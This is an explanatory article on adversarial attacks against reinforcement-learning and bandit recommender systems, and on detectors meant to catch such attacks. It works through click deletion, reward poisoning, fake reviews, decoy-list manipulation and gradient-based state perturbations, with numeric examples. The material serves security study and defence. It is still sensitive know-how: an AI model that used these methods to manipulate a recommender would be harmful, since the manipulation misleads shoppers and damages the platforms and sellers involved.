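# Detecting attacks on reinforcement-learning recommender systems without knowing the attack method

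## How a reinforcement-learning recommender works and where it can be attacked

A recommender system chooses what to show a person next, such as a song, a pair of running shoes or a short video. Most recommenders learn from records of past behaviour to predict what someone will click on or buy. An *interactive recommender* repeatedly recommends an item, observes how the user responds, and adjusts its next suggestion. One way to build such a system is with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time.

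A reinforcement-learning recommender relies on *feedback* from outside the system, such as clicks, ratings and purchases. Anyone who can fake this feedback, or tamper with the data that describe it, can make the system recommend badly. Defenders seldom know which method an attacker will choose, so some researchers build *attack-agnostic detectors*, programs meant to flag an attack even when its method is new to them. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection on Reinforcement Learning-Based Interactive Recommender Systems* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presented a detector for this kind of recommender that examines the recommender's choices, and *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Recommender Systems* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) extended it.

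### One session, three recommendations

Researchers usually describe the exchange between recommender and user as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices made in sequence. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present situation and choice, so the description of the present must include anything in the past that matters. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) model a music feed this way in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, and their version is simple enough to follow by hand.

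The *state* is the list of tracks the listener has heard and how they responded to each. The *action* is the track the recommender plays next. The *reward* is 1 if the listener presses "like" and 0 otherwise, plus a tenth of the fraction of the track they heard, so it lies between 0 and 1.1. The *policy* is the rule that gives each track in the catalogue a probability of being played next in the current state.

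Suppose a listener's history is mostly piano jazz. The policy recommends a track by a piano trio, and the listener hears 80% of it without pressing anything, which gives a reward of 0.08. The system appends the track and the response to the history, and this new state slightly changes the policy's probabilities. The policy next picks a track by a bossa nova guitarist, which the listener plays to the end and likes, for a reward of 1.1. The history now contains a liked guitar piece, so the third recommendation is a song by a singer who recorded with the guitarist. The listener skips it a tenth of the way through, for a reward of 0.01, and closes the app.

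Matveev and colleagues discount each later reward by a factor of 0.9 per step, so the session is worth 0.08 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 0.01, or about 1.08. This total is unknown when the session begins, so the recommender estimates it using a *value function*, which gives the expected discounted reward for a given state and track from the current step to the end of the session.

The recommender uses feedback in two ways. The like for the guitarist is a reward the recommender can learn from, and it is also part of the state it uses to make the third choice. An attacker who fakes a like can therefore change the next recommendation, even if the system never trains on that like.

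### Bandits and full reinforcement learning

A simpler family of methods is called the *multi-armed bandit*, after the slot machine. A bandit learns how much immediate reward each choice brings and balances picking the choice that looks best against trying others. Some versions also take account of who the user is. Matveev and colleagues describe a bandit as a one-step decision process, in which each user arrives and gets a recommendation that does not affect the next situation.

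Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the feed can play a familiar hit with an expected reward of 0.5, after which the listener gets bored and the rest of the session brings 0.2. Or it can play a less familiar track worth 0.1 now, which leads to music worth 1.0 later. A bandit plays the hit because its immediate reward is higher. A system that uses full reinforcement learning, with later reward discounted by a factor of 0.9, compares 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.68 with 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.0 and plays the other track. It learns these totals using the rule that the value of an action should equal its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. An error in one estimate can therefore spread to the estimates for the choices that led there, which is one reason a little false feedback may have a large effect.

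Looking ahead does seem to increase viewing. In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in a live test with 40 million users on a video platform. One policy always showed the video that the user was most likely to save. The other started from the same network but had learned to maximise expected saves over the whole session. The second policy increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%.

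How widely real products use reinforcement learning depends on what one counts. Ben Ayed and colleagues, who work at Pinterest, wrote in 2025 that deployment at web scale "remains scarce", citing the difficulty of exploring hundreds of millions of items and the cost of rebuilding working pipelines. Large trials had already taken place, however. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes one that covered 20% of users, more than 20 million people, on the Kwai live-stream feed from July to October 2024, and then a 20% cohort on the Kuaishou short-video feed. Since then, companies have adopted reinforcement learning mainly as a finishing stage for *generative recommenders*, which use a language model to generate a short code for the next item. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, list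 ten such systems from Taobao, Tmall, JD, Pinterest and Kuaishou. The list slightly overstates the use of reinforcement learning, because three of the ten use only direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and one Taobao system's reinforcement-learning stage gave a marginal gain and had not been deployed.

Most of these systems also lack the full loop of the music feed. Matveev and colleagues argue that OneRec, Kuaishou's generative recommender, learns to agree with a reward model (another network that scores candidate items) and does not optimise long-term reward. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), some of them Kuaishou staff, likewise take their reward from a frozen scoring model in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*. Technical problems may be one reason for this caution. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation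 System* (2026) lists unstable value estimates and sensitivity to shifts in the logged data among the obstacles to conventional methods. When the scoring model is frozen, a fake click no longer changes the reward directly, so an attacker has to get false records into the data from which that model learns.

### Embeddings

A recommender represents each user and each item as an *embedding*, a list of numbers (a vector) that training adjusts until the vectors of things that belong together lie close together. In the system that Cao and colleagues attacked, each vector has 100 numbers. To estimate how well an item suits a user, that system adds the user's vector to a vector that stands for "purchased", multiplies each number in the result by the corresponding number in the item's vector, sums the products, and adds a constant specific to the item.

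The individual numbers in an item's vector have no meaning that a person could name. Someone looking at a doctored photograph may notice odd pixels, but a shampoo whose 37th coordinate has changed from 0.12 to 0.22 looks like any other row of decimals, and there are tens of thousands of rows. Cao and colleagues conclude that an attacker of a recommender can make larger changes than an attacker of images or text, because checking the vectors by hand would take an enormous amount of work.

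The argument is plausible, though neither they nor Wang and colleagues tested it on people. A program that compares an item's vector with a protected copy would also detect any change immediately, without human inspection. This is harder for a state, because the system computes a new one after every response and there is no earlier copy to compare it with.

### PGPR, the recommender in the experiments

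The system under attack in both papers is PGPR (Policy-Guided Path Reasoning). *Reinforcement Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Explainable Recommendation* (Xian, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced PGPR to provide an explanation with each recommendation. PGPR works on a *knowledge graph*, a network whose nodes are users, products, brands, product categories and feature words from reviews, and whose links record facts such as "this user purchased this product" or "reviewers describe this product with this word". Xian and colleagues built four such graphs from Amazon data. The one for beauty products has 22,363 users, 12,101 products and 22,564 feature words.

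To recommend something, the program starts at the user's node and follows three links. In one published example, it goes from a user to a shampoo the user had bought, then to the word "nourish" in the shampoo's reviews, then to a conditioner whose reviews share the word. The program recommends the conditioner, and the chain of links serves as the explanation. Such a chain of four nodes is called a *path*, and the detector of Cao and colleagues later classifies these paths as attacked or clean.

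The walk is itself a decision process, whose state consists of four vectors (the user, the current node, the previous node and the last link), 400 numbers in all. An action is a choice among the outgoing links, which a scoring rule trims to at most 250. The reward comes only at the end and is 0 if the walk stops at something other than a product. Otherwise it is the product's suitability score for this user divided by the highest score of any product, with negative values set to 0. After training, the program keeps the 25 most probable links at the first step, five from each of those at the second and one from each of those at the third, which gives 125 paths per user on the beauty data. It ranks the products it reaches and shows the top ten. In the beauty test, the top ten included something the user went on to buy for 14.4% of users, against 12.8% for the best rival method.

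Cao and colleagues call PGPR an interactive recommender, but the term fits their experiment poorly because no user responds between PGPR's steps. Those steps are hops inside a single recommendation, whereas the steps of the music feed are successive recommendations to a person who responds to each one. A formula computes PGPR's reward from stored vectors. The two papers therefore measure how PGPR behaves when somebody alters its vectors, and whether a detector can tell. Neither paper includes an experiment with false clicks.

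### Where an attacker can interfere

The most obvious attack is *false feedback*, such as fake clicks. In the music feed, playing a track to the end and liking it produces a reward of 1.1 whether the listener is a fan, a paid worker or a script. Attackers don't need to break into the system, because they can use the same buttons as everyone else.

A *state perturbation* directly changes the numbers that describe the user's situation, so that the policy chooses differently. Cao and colleagues define the attacker's aim as minimizing the recommender's total reward while keeping the altered state within a set distance of the true one. The attacker needs access to the state while the system transmits or stores it. Wang and colleagues name the man-in-the-middle attack as one way to get it, in which somebody intercepts and rewrites the traffic between the user's browser and the service. Their experiments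 leave out that step and add the perturbation directly to PGPR's vectors. Traffic between a browser and a shop would normally carry clicks and item numbers, while the embeddings stay on the company's servers, so this attacker probably needs insider access or has to break into those servers.

Fake accounts work more slowly, since they are meant to leave records that enter the next round of training. Xian and colleagues did not study attacks on PGPR, but it could be attacked this way because its feature words come from customer reviews. A batch of invented reviews calling a product "nourishing" would add links that lead walks towards it, provided the word passes the filter that drops very common or uninformative ones.

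A seller could attack a recommender through an item's text, without fake clicks or fake customers. In the generative recommenders that Chen and colleagues examine, a program computes a three-symbol code for each item from its text, and items with similar content share their leading symbols. A seller could therefore rewrite a product's description to give it a code similar to a popular item's. This is an inference from the design, since Chen and colleagues studied accuracy rather than attacks.

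These routes also differ in timing. An attack at *test time* feeds misleading input to the trained system without changing it. An attack at *training time*, often called poisoning, corrupts what the system learns, and the damage persists after the attack ends. Perturbing PGPR's vectors is a test-time attack, while fake accounts are mostly used for poisoning. False feedback can do both, because many services reuse the data they log for training. Ben Ayed and colleagues, for instance, record live sessions to improve later training.

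Attackers also vary in what they know. A *white-box* attacker has the recommender's internal parameters and can calculate which small change to the input will do the most harm. A *black-box* attacker sees only the inputs and outputs. However, a perturbation computed on one model can also work against another, so a black-box attacker may use a substitute model to develop an attack. Wang and colleagues study white-box attacks. They also call their detector "white-box", while the 2020 paper calls essentially the same detector "black-box". "Black-box" seems the better label, because the detector uses only the paths that PGPR chooses, not its parameters.

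### Counting alarms

A detector sorts cases into attacks and non-attacks, and it can go wrong in two ways. Suppose it examines 10,000 paths, of which 100 are the result of an attack:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No attack | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

*Recall* is the share of attacks that the detector catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of clean cases that it flags: 495 of 9,900, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, and it comes to 90 of 585, about 15%. Researchers often combine precision and recall into a single score, *F1*, their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower of the two; here it is 0.26. (The papers on PGPR also grade its recommendations by "precision" and "recall", which is a separate matter from how well a detector works.)

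*Prevalence* is the share of all cases that are really attacks, 1% in the table. Recall is measured only on attacks and the false-positive rate only on clean cases, so they need not change when attacks become more common, but precision rises. If 5,000 of the 10,000 paths were attacks, the same detector would catch 4,500 of them and raise 250 false alarms, for a precision of about 95%.

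## Why a little false feedback can redirect a recommender that learns

Attacks on feedback can succeed even when they are much rarer than the 1% in the table above, because a learning recommender shows an item less once its feedback looks poor, and an item that few people see gathers little new feedback to correct its record. An attacker who wants to promote one product therefore needs to spoil the feedback on rival products only on the few occasions when the recommender still tries them.

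The effect is easiest to see in a bandit, a program that recommends one item per round. It has to keep trying items that look poor, in case they had an unlucky start. An *ε-greedy* bandit does this by picking an item at random in a small, usually shrinking, share of rounds. A bandit that uses *upper confidence bounds* (UCB) instead adds a bonus to each item's average reward and recommends the item with the highest total. In UCB1, the textbook version, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the bandit has recommended the item. The bonus shrinks when the bandit recommends the item and grows slowly when it recommends others, so it retries even poor items, but at longer and longer intervals.

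### A worked example

Suppose a shop's recommender uses UCB1 to choose between two products, A and a target that an attacker wants to promote. Users click A 60% of the time and the target 40% of the time. Without interference, the recommender would eventually show A in most rounds. The attacker intercepts the users' feedback and deletes every click on A, so A's click rate appears to be 0%, 40 percentage points below the target's.

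The standard guarantee for UCB1 is that the expected number of times it shows an inferior item in T rounds is at most 8 ln T / Δ² plus a constant of about 4, where Δ is the gap between the item's average reward and the best item's. With Δ = 0.4, the main term is 50 ln T, or about 460 showings of A in 10,000 rounds and about 690 in 1,000,000.

These are upper bounds on the average over many possible runs, and the usual number is much lower. It can be estimated directly because A's falsified average is always zero. UCB1 shows A only when A's bonus exceeds the target's average plus the target's small bonus, and solving this condition for n gives the estimates in the third column below.

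| Rounds | Upper bound on showings of A | Estimated showings of A | Estimated clicks deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 460 | 94 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 690 | 168 | 101 |

The shop loses about 200,000 clicks when the attacker deletes about 100 clicks in a million rounds. That loss is a third of the clicks it would have had from showing A every time.

Faking clicks on the target would take far more false feedback. If that attack worked, the recommender would show the target in nearly every round, and the attacker would have to keep the target's click rate above 60% throughout. This takes about one false click every five rounds, or 200,000 in a million rounds.

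### The logarithmic-cost result

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, proved that an attacker can do this without knowing how popular any item is. Against both ε-greedy and UCB programs, their attacker gets the target chosen in T − o(T) of T rounds, which means all but a share that shrinks towards zero as T grows. The total amount by which the attacker alters the rewards grows only in proportion to log T. (For ε-greedy this holds when the rate of random picks falls in proportion to 1/t, as is usual.)

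The attacker keeps a running average of each item's rewards. Whenever the program tries an item other than the target, the attacker subtracts just enough from the reward to hold that item's average below the target's, with a safety margin that shrinks as evidence about the target builds up. When the program chooses the target, the attacker leaves the reward unchanged.

In one simulation with two items, the better item's average reward was 0.1 higher than the target's. An ε-greedy program chose the target in 6 of 10,000 rounds without the attack and in 9,994 with it. A UCB program chose the target in 156 of 10 million rounds without the attack and in all but 2 with it.

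The proof assumes that the rewards are sub-Gaussian (extreme values are no more common than under a bell curve) and that the attacker knows how noisy they are. It also assumes that the attacker sees each choice and its true reward before the program receives the reward, and can change the reward by any amount. That last assumption helps explain the figure of 2 in 10 million, since one hugely negative reward can keep the program from choosing an item for a very long time.

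Jun and colleagues justify assuming such an attacker by noting that large systems choose items, collect rewards and update the policy in separate modules, so somebody could tamper with the data between them. A click farm has less control because it can't delete a real customer's click. Its accounts can only ignore A and click the target. If they make up a share f of all visitors in the worked example, A's click rate falls to 0.6(1 − f) and the target's rises to 0.4(1 − f) + f. The two rates are equal when f is one sixth, so the farm would have to supply more than a sixth of all traffic for as long as it wanted to keep the target on top. Such an attack leaves many more traces, including the accounts themselves. The logarithmic attack cost applies to an attacker who can choose which responses to alter.

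### Clicks and ranked lists

Real recommenders usually show several items at once and learn from whether users click each one. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains why the 2018 method breaks down here. The method may require the attacker to remove a fractional number of clicks, such as 0.3 or 1.4. Rounding up wastes effort, while doing nothing may let a rival item back in.

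When no valid change would push a rival's average far enough below the latest estimate for the target, the attacker uses the target's estimate from the last round in which a valid change was enough. This provably always yields a valid click record and, over a long run, keeps the total change to the feedback logarithmic against UCB.

Their experiments ran a UCB algorithm for ranked lists for 100,000 rounds on a synthetic set of 16 items, shown in lists of eight, and on 100 films from the MovieLens ratings data, shown in lists of ten. They compared the new attack with a cruder one, which picks a few companion items to fill the list alongside the target and deletes every click on anything else. The two attacks placed the target in the list about equally often, but the new one needed 50% fewer alterations on the synthetic data and 40% fewer on the film data. A still simpler attack, which deleted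 every click on anything but the target, failed even though its deletions grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The deletions never stopped because the list always had other places to fill.

The attacker can even stop early against some ranking programs. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) introduces an attack called "attack-then-quit" on two such programs, BatchRank and TopRank. BatchRank begins with all items in one group and splits the group once it has enough evidence that some items are more attractive than others. After a split, it always places the better group first. The attacker reports a click on the target every time it appears, and no click on anything else, then stops once BatchRank has placed the target in a group of its own at the top.

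Against BatchRank, the attack lasts 16 L ln T rounds, where L is the number of items and T is the total number of rounds. With 50 items, as in the paper's experiments, and a million rounds, that is about 11,000 rounds, or 1.1% of the total. This requires many more alterations than the two-product example, but the feedback in the other 98.9% of rounds is genuine.

They also studied an attacker who leaves the clicks alone and changes the list the user sees, for instance through a malicious browser extension. The attacker replaces rival products with unattractive decoys, and when users ignore the decoys, the program records this as a lack of interest in the rivals. Under this attack, TopRank began ranking the target first after almost 500 rounds, while BatchRank took about 60,000. Because every response comes from a real person, the attack would be hard to notice from the clicks alone.

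### An attack that needs only the regret rate

The attacks on UCB and BatchRank require knowing which program is in use. The attack in Ma and Zhou's *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) requires knowing only how fast the program's *regret* grows. Regret is the total reward the program would have collected by always choosing the single best item, minus the total it did collect. A "no-regret" program has regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, at a rate T^α with α below 1.

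Feedback is a loss between 0 and 1, where lower is better. When the program chooses any item other than the attacker's target, the attacker reports the worst possible loss, 1, and otherwise leaves the feedback alone. The target is then the best item in the altered feedback, so every other choice adds to the program's regret. Because the regret grows slowly, such choices must be rare, and so must the alterations. An attacker therefore needs fewer alterations to hijack a program that learns faster.

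This reasoning works if the target's loss always stays a fixed distance below 1. The attacker's total change to the feedback then grows no faster than T^α, and Ma and Zhou proved that no attack that works against every program with that regret rate can do better. If the target may have the maximum loss in some rounds, the attacker must also improve the target's feedback slightly, and the guaranteed limit on the total change rises to T^((1+α)/2). Their lower bound does not match this higher rate, and they leave the gap as an open problem.

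For Exp3, a standard program that chooses at random with changing probabilities, α is ½, so the attacker's total alteration to the feedback grows like √T, much faster than log T. In an experiment with two items, the target had a constant loss of 0.5 and its rival a loss of 0. Over a million rounds, Exp3 chose the target 1.5% of the time without the attack and 98.5% with it, and the average alteration was about 0.01 per round. Over only 1,000 rounds, the attack made Exp3 choose the target 81.5% of the time, with an average alteration of 0.19 per round. When the target had the worst possible loss in every round, Exp3 still chose it in 92.4% of a million rounds under attack, with an average alteration of 0.11 per round.

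### What carries over to deep reinforcement learning

A bandit keeps a separate record for each item, whereas deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose actions over many steps, and its estimates for different items and situations share the same parameters. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes research on the security of these systems as comparatively limited, and treats false rewards as one kind of attack alongside state perturbations and changes to the actions or the model.

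As with bandits, an attacker can redirect at least some reinforcement-learning programs by falsifying relatively little feedback. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies *linear* decision processes, in which the rewards and the chances of moving to each next state are weighted sums of a fixed list of features. The attacker leaves the rewards alone while the program follows the target policy and falsifies them when it deviates. A no-regret program deviates less and less often, so the total amount of falsification grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

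However, this is not always possible. If the target's features lie exactly halfway between those of A and B, its expected reward in a linear model is the average of theirs, so no false rewards that fit the model can make it better than both. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turned this kind of constraint into an exact test, an optimisation problem that has a positive solution if and only if an attack can succeed with little false feedback. When it has none, the false feedback needed to force the target policy on even an ordinary learning program can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Some recommenders may therefore have targets that take a lot of false feedback to promote simply because of where the targets' embeddings lie.

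It is unclear how far this applies to a real deep recommender. For deep reinforcement-learning tasks, the researchers learned a linear approximation of each task and tested that. Their test correctly predicted which approximations were vulnerable, but they caution that its predictions may not hold for the original tasks. The proofs also depend on regret guarantees that deep networks generally lack. Finally, a false reward for one item changes parameters that other items share, which could spread the damage or hurt the target too.

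The logarithmic result applies only to programs that update as they go. Many large recommenders also learn from logged data, where the attacker can't rely on the program to stop showing a rival item. If the log contains a million showings of A with 600,000 clicks, the attacker must change 200,000 of those clicks to non-clicks to pull A's average down to 40%.

Some attackers want only to do damage. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) describes one who targets a deep reinforcement-learning program that controls a wireless network. This attacker knows both the environment and the learning algorithm, waits until the program is doing well, and then shrinks its reward or reverses the reward's sign, so that the program learns to avoid good actions. The logarithmic argument does not apply to the amount of interference this attack needs, because the attacker interferes when the program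 is doing well rather than during its rare experiments.

### Learners that tolerate some manipulation

Researchers have also designed programs that keep working when an attacker tampers with a limited number of rounds. In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Lai (2020) studied an attacker who swaps the program's chosen item for another, so that the program credits the response to the wrong item. They showed that this attacker can also steer UCB to a target item, unless the target is the worst item, using a number of swaps that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. They then built a defence, MOUCB, which must be given an upper limit A on the number of swaps.

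If up to A responses may be false, say 100, an item with no clicks in 50 showings might still be the best one, because all 50 responses could be false. MOUCB therefore begins by showing every item 2A times. It then adds to each item's UCB score an allowance for the largest error that A false responses could have caused. This allowance shrinks as MOUCB shows the item more often.

The simulation had ten items and 10 million rounds, the attacker could make 2,000 swaps, and A was 3,000. MOUCB chose the best item almost as often as an ordinary UCB program did with no attacker present. But for the first 60,000 rounds, it showed good and bad items equally often. With the average rewards used in the simulation, this phase lost about 27,000 units of reward, or 0.27% of the maximum possible.

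The program needs more recommendations as the catalogue grows. With the same A, it would have to make more than 72 million before it began to favour any of the 12,101 beauty products in PGPR's data. MOUCB's regret also grows in proportion to A once A exceeds log T, so an operator who sets this limit too high increases regret for protection that isn't needed. If the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

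Ma and Zhou tested that last case with falsified losses rather than swaps. They attacked ExpRb, a version of Exp3 that tolerates a stated budget of manipulation. In the example with constant losses of 0.5 and 0, and a budget of 1,000 for a million rounds, ExpRb still chose the attacker's target 98.3% of the time. With a budget of about 250,000, it chose the target 63.2% of the time, and the attacker had to alter the feedback by 0.37 per round. The total manipulation exceeded the budget in both cases.

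They also point out that low regret does not guarantee protection. If two products are equally popular, the shop loses no clicks by showing only one of them, but the choice matters a great deal to the seller of the other. A defence that limits only the shop's losses would allow this.

### Why early detection matters

In the worked example, more than half of the false feedback in a million rounds falls in the first 10,000. The attacker deletes only about 45 clicks in the remaining 990,000 rounds. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate would raise about 49,500 false alarms in those rounds and at most about 45 correct ones.

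Recovery also gets slower over time. Once the deletions stop, UCB1 can correct itself only when it next tries A, which happens about once every 600 rounds around the 10,000th round and about once every 75,000 around the millionth. The shop loses roughly one click for every five rounds it waits, so it has lost about 2,000 clicks by the 10,000th round and 200,000 by the millionth.

Items with little feedback are the easiest to suppress. If A already had 6,000 clicks from 10,000 showings when the attack began, the attacker would have to delete all the clicks from roughly the next 5,000 showings, about 3,000 clicks, to bring its average down to 40%. A detector is therefore most useful when an item is new or when a recommender has just begun to learn. It has to catch an attack-then-quit attacker before they stop, because later feedback is genuine and BatchRank does not reconsider the ranking.

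## The attacks used to test detectors

A detector meant to catch unfamiliar attacks has to be tested on several different ones. Cao and colleagues used five attacks on PGPR, a recommender that walks through a graph of shoppers and products, and Wang and colleagues added a sixth. All six change PGPR's state at test time without adding false clicks.

### The attacker's objective

Cao and colleagues write the attacker's aim, a lower total reward without too large a change to the state, as an optimisation problem:

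minimise Σ Q(s_t + δ, a_t) over δ, subject to S(s_t, s_t + δ) ≤ l

Here s_t is the state at step t, δ is the list of changes the attacker adds to it, and a_t is the action the policy chooses given the altered state. Q is the value function, S measures the distance between the true state and the altered one, and l is the largest distance allowed.

Q is only the recommender's estimate, and the attacker feeds the recommender false numbers. A change could lower the estimate without making the recommendations worse. Both papers therefore measure the damage separately, by comparing the recommended products with purchases held back from training.

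### Three ways to spend a budget

Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014 to fool image classifiers. It finds a harmful change to an input in a single calculation, using the *gradient*, which lists how steeply a measure of error rises as each number in the input increases. FGSM changes every number by the same amount ε, increasing it where the gradient is positive and decreasing it where the gradient is negative.

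Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied FGSM to programs that had learned Atari games, and added two variants that limit the change in other ways. If g is the gradient and d is the number of values in the state, the three forms are:

- l∞: δ = ε · sign(g). No value may change by more than ε.
- l2: δ = ε√d · g / ‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the length of the gradient. The change may have a length of at most ε√d.
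- l1: the attacker has a total budget of εd and spends it on the values with the steepest gradient.

Suppose a state has only three values, (0.50, −0.20, 0.10), the gradient is (2, −3, 6), and ε is 0.1. The gradient's length is √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7.

| Form | Change | Altered state | Estimated rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | +0.10, −0.10, +0.10 | 0.60, −0.30, 0.20 | 1.10 |
| l2 | +0.05, −0.07, +0.15 | 0.55, −0.27, 0.25 | 1.21 |
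| l1 | 0, 0, +0.30 | 0.50, −0.20, 0.40 | 1.80 |

The last column is the sum of each change times its gradient, which estimates the attack's effect by treating the network as linear. Under that assumption, at the same ε, the l2 form always has at least as large an effect as the l∞ form, and the l1 form has at least as large an effect as the l2 form if it can put its whole budget into one value.

An l1 attack on a picture can't put its whole budget into one pixel, because a pixel has a maximum brightness. The l1 attack on the game Pong had to spread its budget over a few pixels, and the result looked like a second ball. The values in an embedding have no such maximum. PGPR's state has 400 values, so with ε = 0.1 the budget would be 40, and all of it could go into a single value. It is unclear whether this happened, because Wang and colleagues write only that they perturb the value with the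 highest gradient, not by how much. If ε was the size of the change, that value moved by only 0.1.

The papers also try to increase different errors. Huang and colleagues use one that grows as the program becomes less likely to choose its preferred action, so following its gradient pushes the program directly towards other choices. Wang and colleagues use the inconsistency between the recommender's value estimates at successive steps. Their attack also shifts PGPR's choices, because PGPR's policy and value network receive the same altered state, but it doesn't aim for any particular shift.

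### Attacks on the choice itself

The other two methods borrowed from image research use the policy's choices instead of its value estimates. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) scores each number in the input by how much changing it would affect the policy's choice, then alters the highest-scoring numbers. Cao and colleagues simplified the scoring, which saved 0.32 seconds per iteration.

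DeepFool looks for the smallest change that makes the policy choose differently. Suppose the policy prefers one link to another by a margin of 0.7, and the gradient of that margin is again (2, −3, 6). Moving the state directly against the gradient by a distance of 0.7 / 7 = 0.1 would reduce the margin to zero, and would change the three values by only about −0.03, +0.04 and −0.09. The true boundary between two choices is usually curved, so DeepFool steps towards the nearest boundary, recalculates and repeats. This is slow with up to 250 links to compare at each hop, and Cao and colleagues compared only a sample of them.

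Such a small change may not matter much at PGPR's first hop, where the program keeps the 25 most probable links. If the two best links swap places, it still follows both. At the last hop it keeps only one link per path, so a swap there leads to a different product.

Attackers now have stronger tools than these. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) lists successors to FGSM that take many small steps instead of one, pulling the change back inside the limit whenever a step exceeds it. It also covers a method designed for reinforcement learning, which predicts future states and pushes the program towards the worst of them. Neither recommender paper tested a detector against these stronger attacks.

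### Swapping parts of two states

The sixth attack uses no gradient. Wang and colleagues call it *counterfactual* because it builds a state that could have occurred but didn't. The idea comes from *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (2020), which proposed it as a way to get more training data. If two balls on a table are not touching, neither affects the other at that moment. A programmer can therefore combine one ball's movement from one recording with the other's from a second, and the result is still physically possible.

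Wang and colleagues attack a recommender by swapping part of its current state with part of a random second state. They keep whatever the two states share, which they expect to include the information that identifies the user, and swap the remaining parts only if these seem causally independent. To test this, they give the second state's remaining part random values, use a causal model to recalculate the first state's remaining part, and check whether it stays about the same. For example, two states from the same user's walks would share the user's vector, and the swap could exchange the products and links around it.

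In an earlier preprint, Wang and colleagues assumed this independence without checking it. The attack's score on the beauty data is the same in both versions, so the experiment may not have included the check.

### Attacking only at decisive moments

An attacker who alters every state leaves more evidence than one who alters a few. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) showed in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that altering a few can be enough. In Pong, for example, a wrong move loses the point only when the ball reaches the paddle. Their *strategically timed* attack measures how decisive a moment is by the gap between the probabilities of the program's most and least preferred actions, and alters the state only when that gap exceeds a threshold. Across five Atari games, it reduced the score as much as attacking at every step, while attacking about a quarter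 as often.

Cao and colleagues changed the rule to use the gap between the two most probable actions, which suits a recommender. Suppose the best link has a probability of 0.40, the next best 0.39, and hundreds of others share the rest. The rule for Atari gives a gap of about 0.40, which suggests a strong preference even though the top two links are almost equally probable. The new rule gives 0.01, so the attacker waits.

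Cao and colleagues describe the damage from attacking a third to a half of the steps in this way as comparable to that of a full attack. Attacking the same share of steps at random did less damage. However, a PGPR walk has only three hops, so attacking a third of the steps alters an average of one hop per walk. The result may not carry over to a music feed that makes a hundred recommendations in a session, though the Atari games, which are much longer, suggest that good timing helps in long sessions too.

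Timing the attack makes it harder to notice, but the attacker has to read the policy's probabilities at each step before deciding whether to act.

All of these attacks only try to make recommendations worse. A seller would rather promote one product, and Lin and colleagues also built an attack closer to that aim, against a game-playing program. It predicts where various sequences of moves would lead, picks the one that ends nearest to a state the attacker has chosen, and alters the program's input so that the program makes the first move in that sequence. Then it plans again. The attack brought the program to the chosen state more than 70% of the time. Steering PGPR's walk to a chosen product would be a similar task, but neither recommender paper tried it.

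### The damage, and two different baselines

The main measure of damage is *normalised discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG), which is higher when a ranked list includes the right products and places them near the top. A product the user bought earns 1 / log₂(i + 1) points in position i, which is 1 point in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. Dividing the total by the highest possible total for that user gives a score between 0 and 1. For a user with two held-back purchases, a top-ten list that has one in third place and lacks the other scores 0.5 / 1.63, or about 0.31. Most users' lists contain no correct product, so the average over all users is low. The papers report it as a percentage.

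The table shows the results on the Amazon beauty data. The percentages in the last two columns are calculated from the scores reported in the two papers.

| Attack | ε | NDCG | Change from 4.654 (2020 baseline) | Change from 5.449 (2022 baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM l1 | 0.1 | 2.695 | −42.1% | −50.5% |
| FGSM l∞ | 0.5 | 2.830 | −39.2% | −48.1% |
| JSMA | – | 2.984 | −35.9% | −45.2% |
| DeepFool | – | 3.280 | −29.5% | −39.8% |
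| FGSM l2 | 1.0 | 4.567 | −1.9% | −16.2% |
| Counterfactual (2022 only) | – | 5.324 | +14.4% | −2.3% |

Both papers report exactly the same scores for the five attacks they share, but the score without an attack rose from 4.654 in 2020 to 5.449 in 2022. Neither paper explains why. The higher baseline makes every attack look more harmful, and the loss from the l2 attack rises from almost nothing to about a sixth of the baseline.

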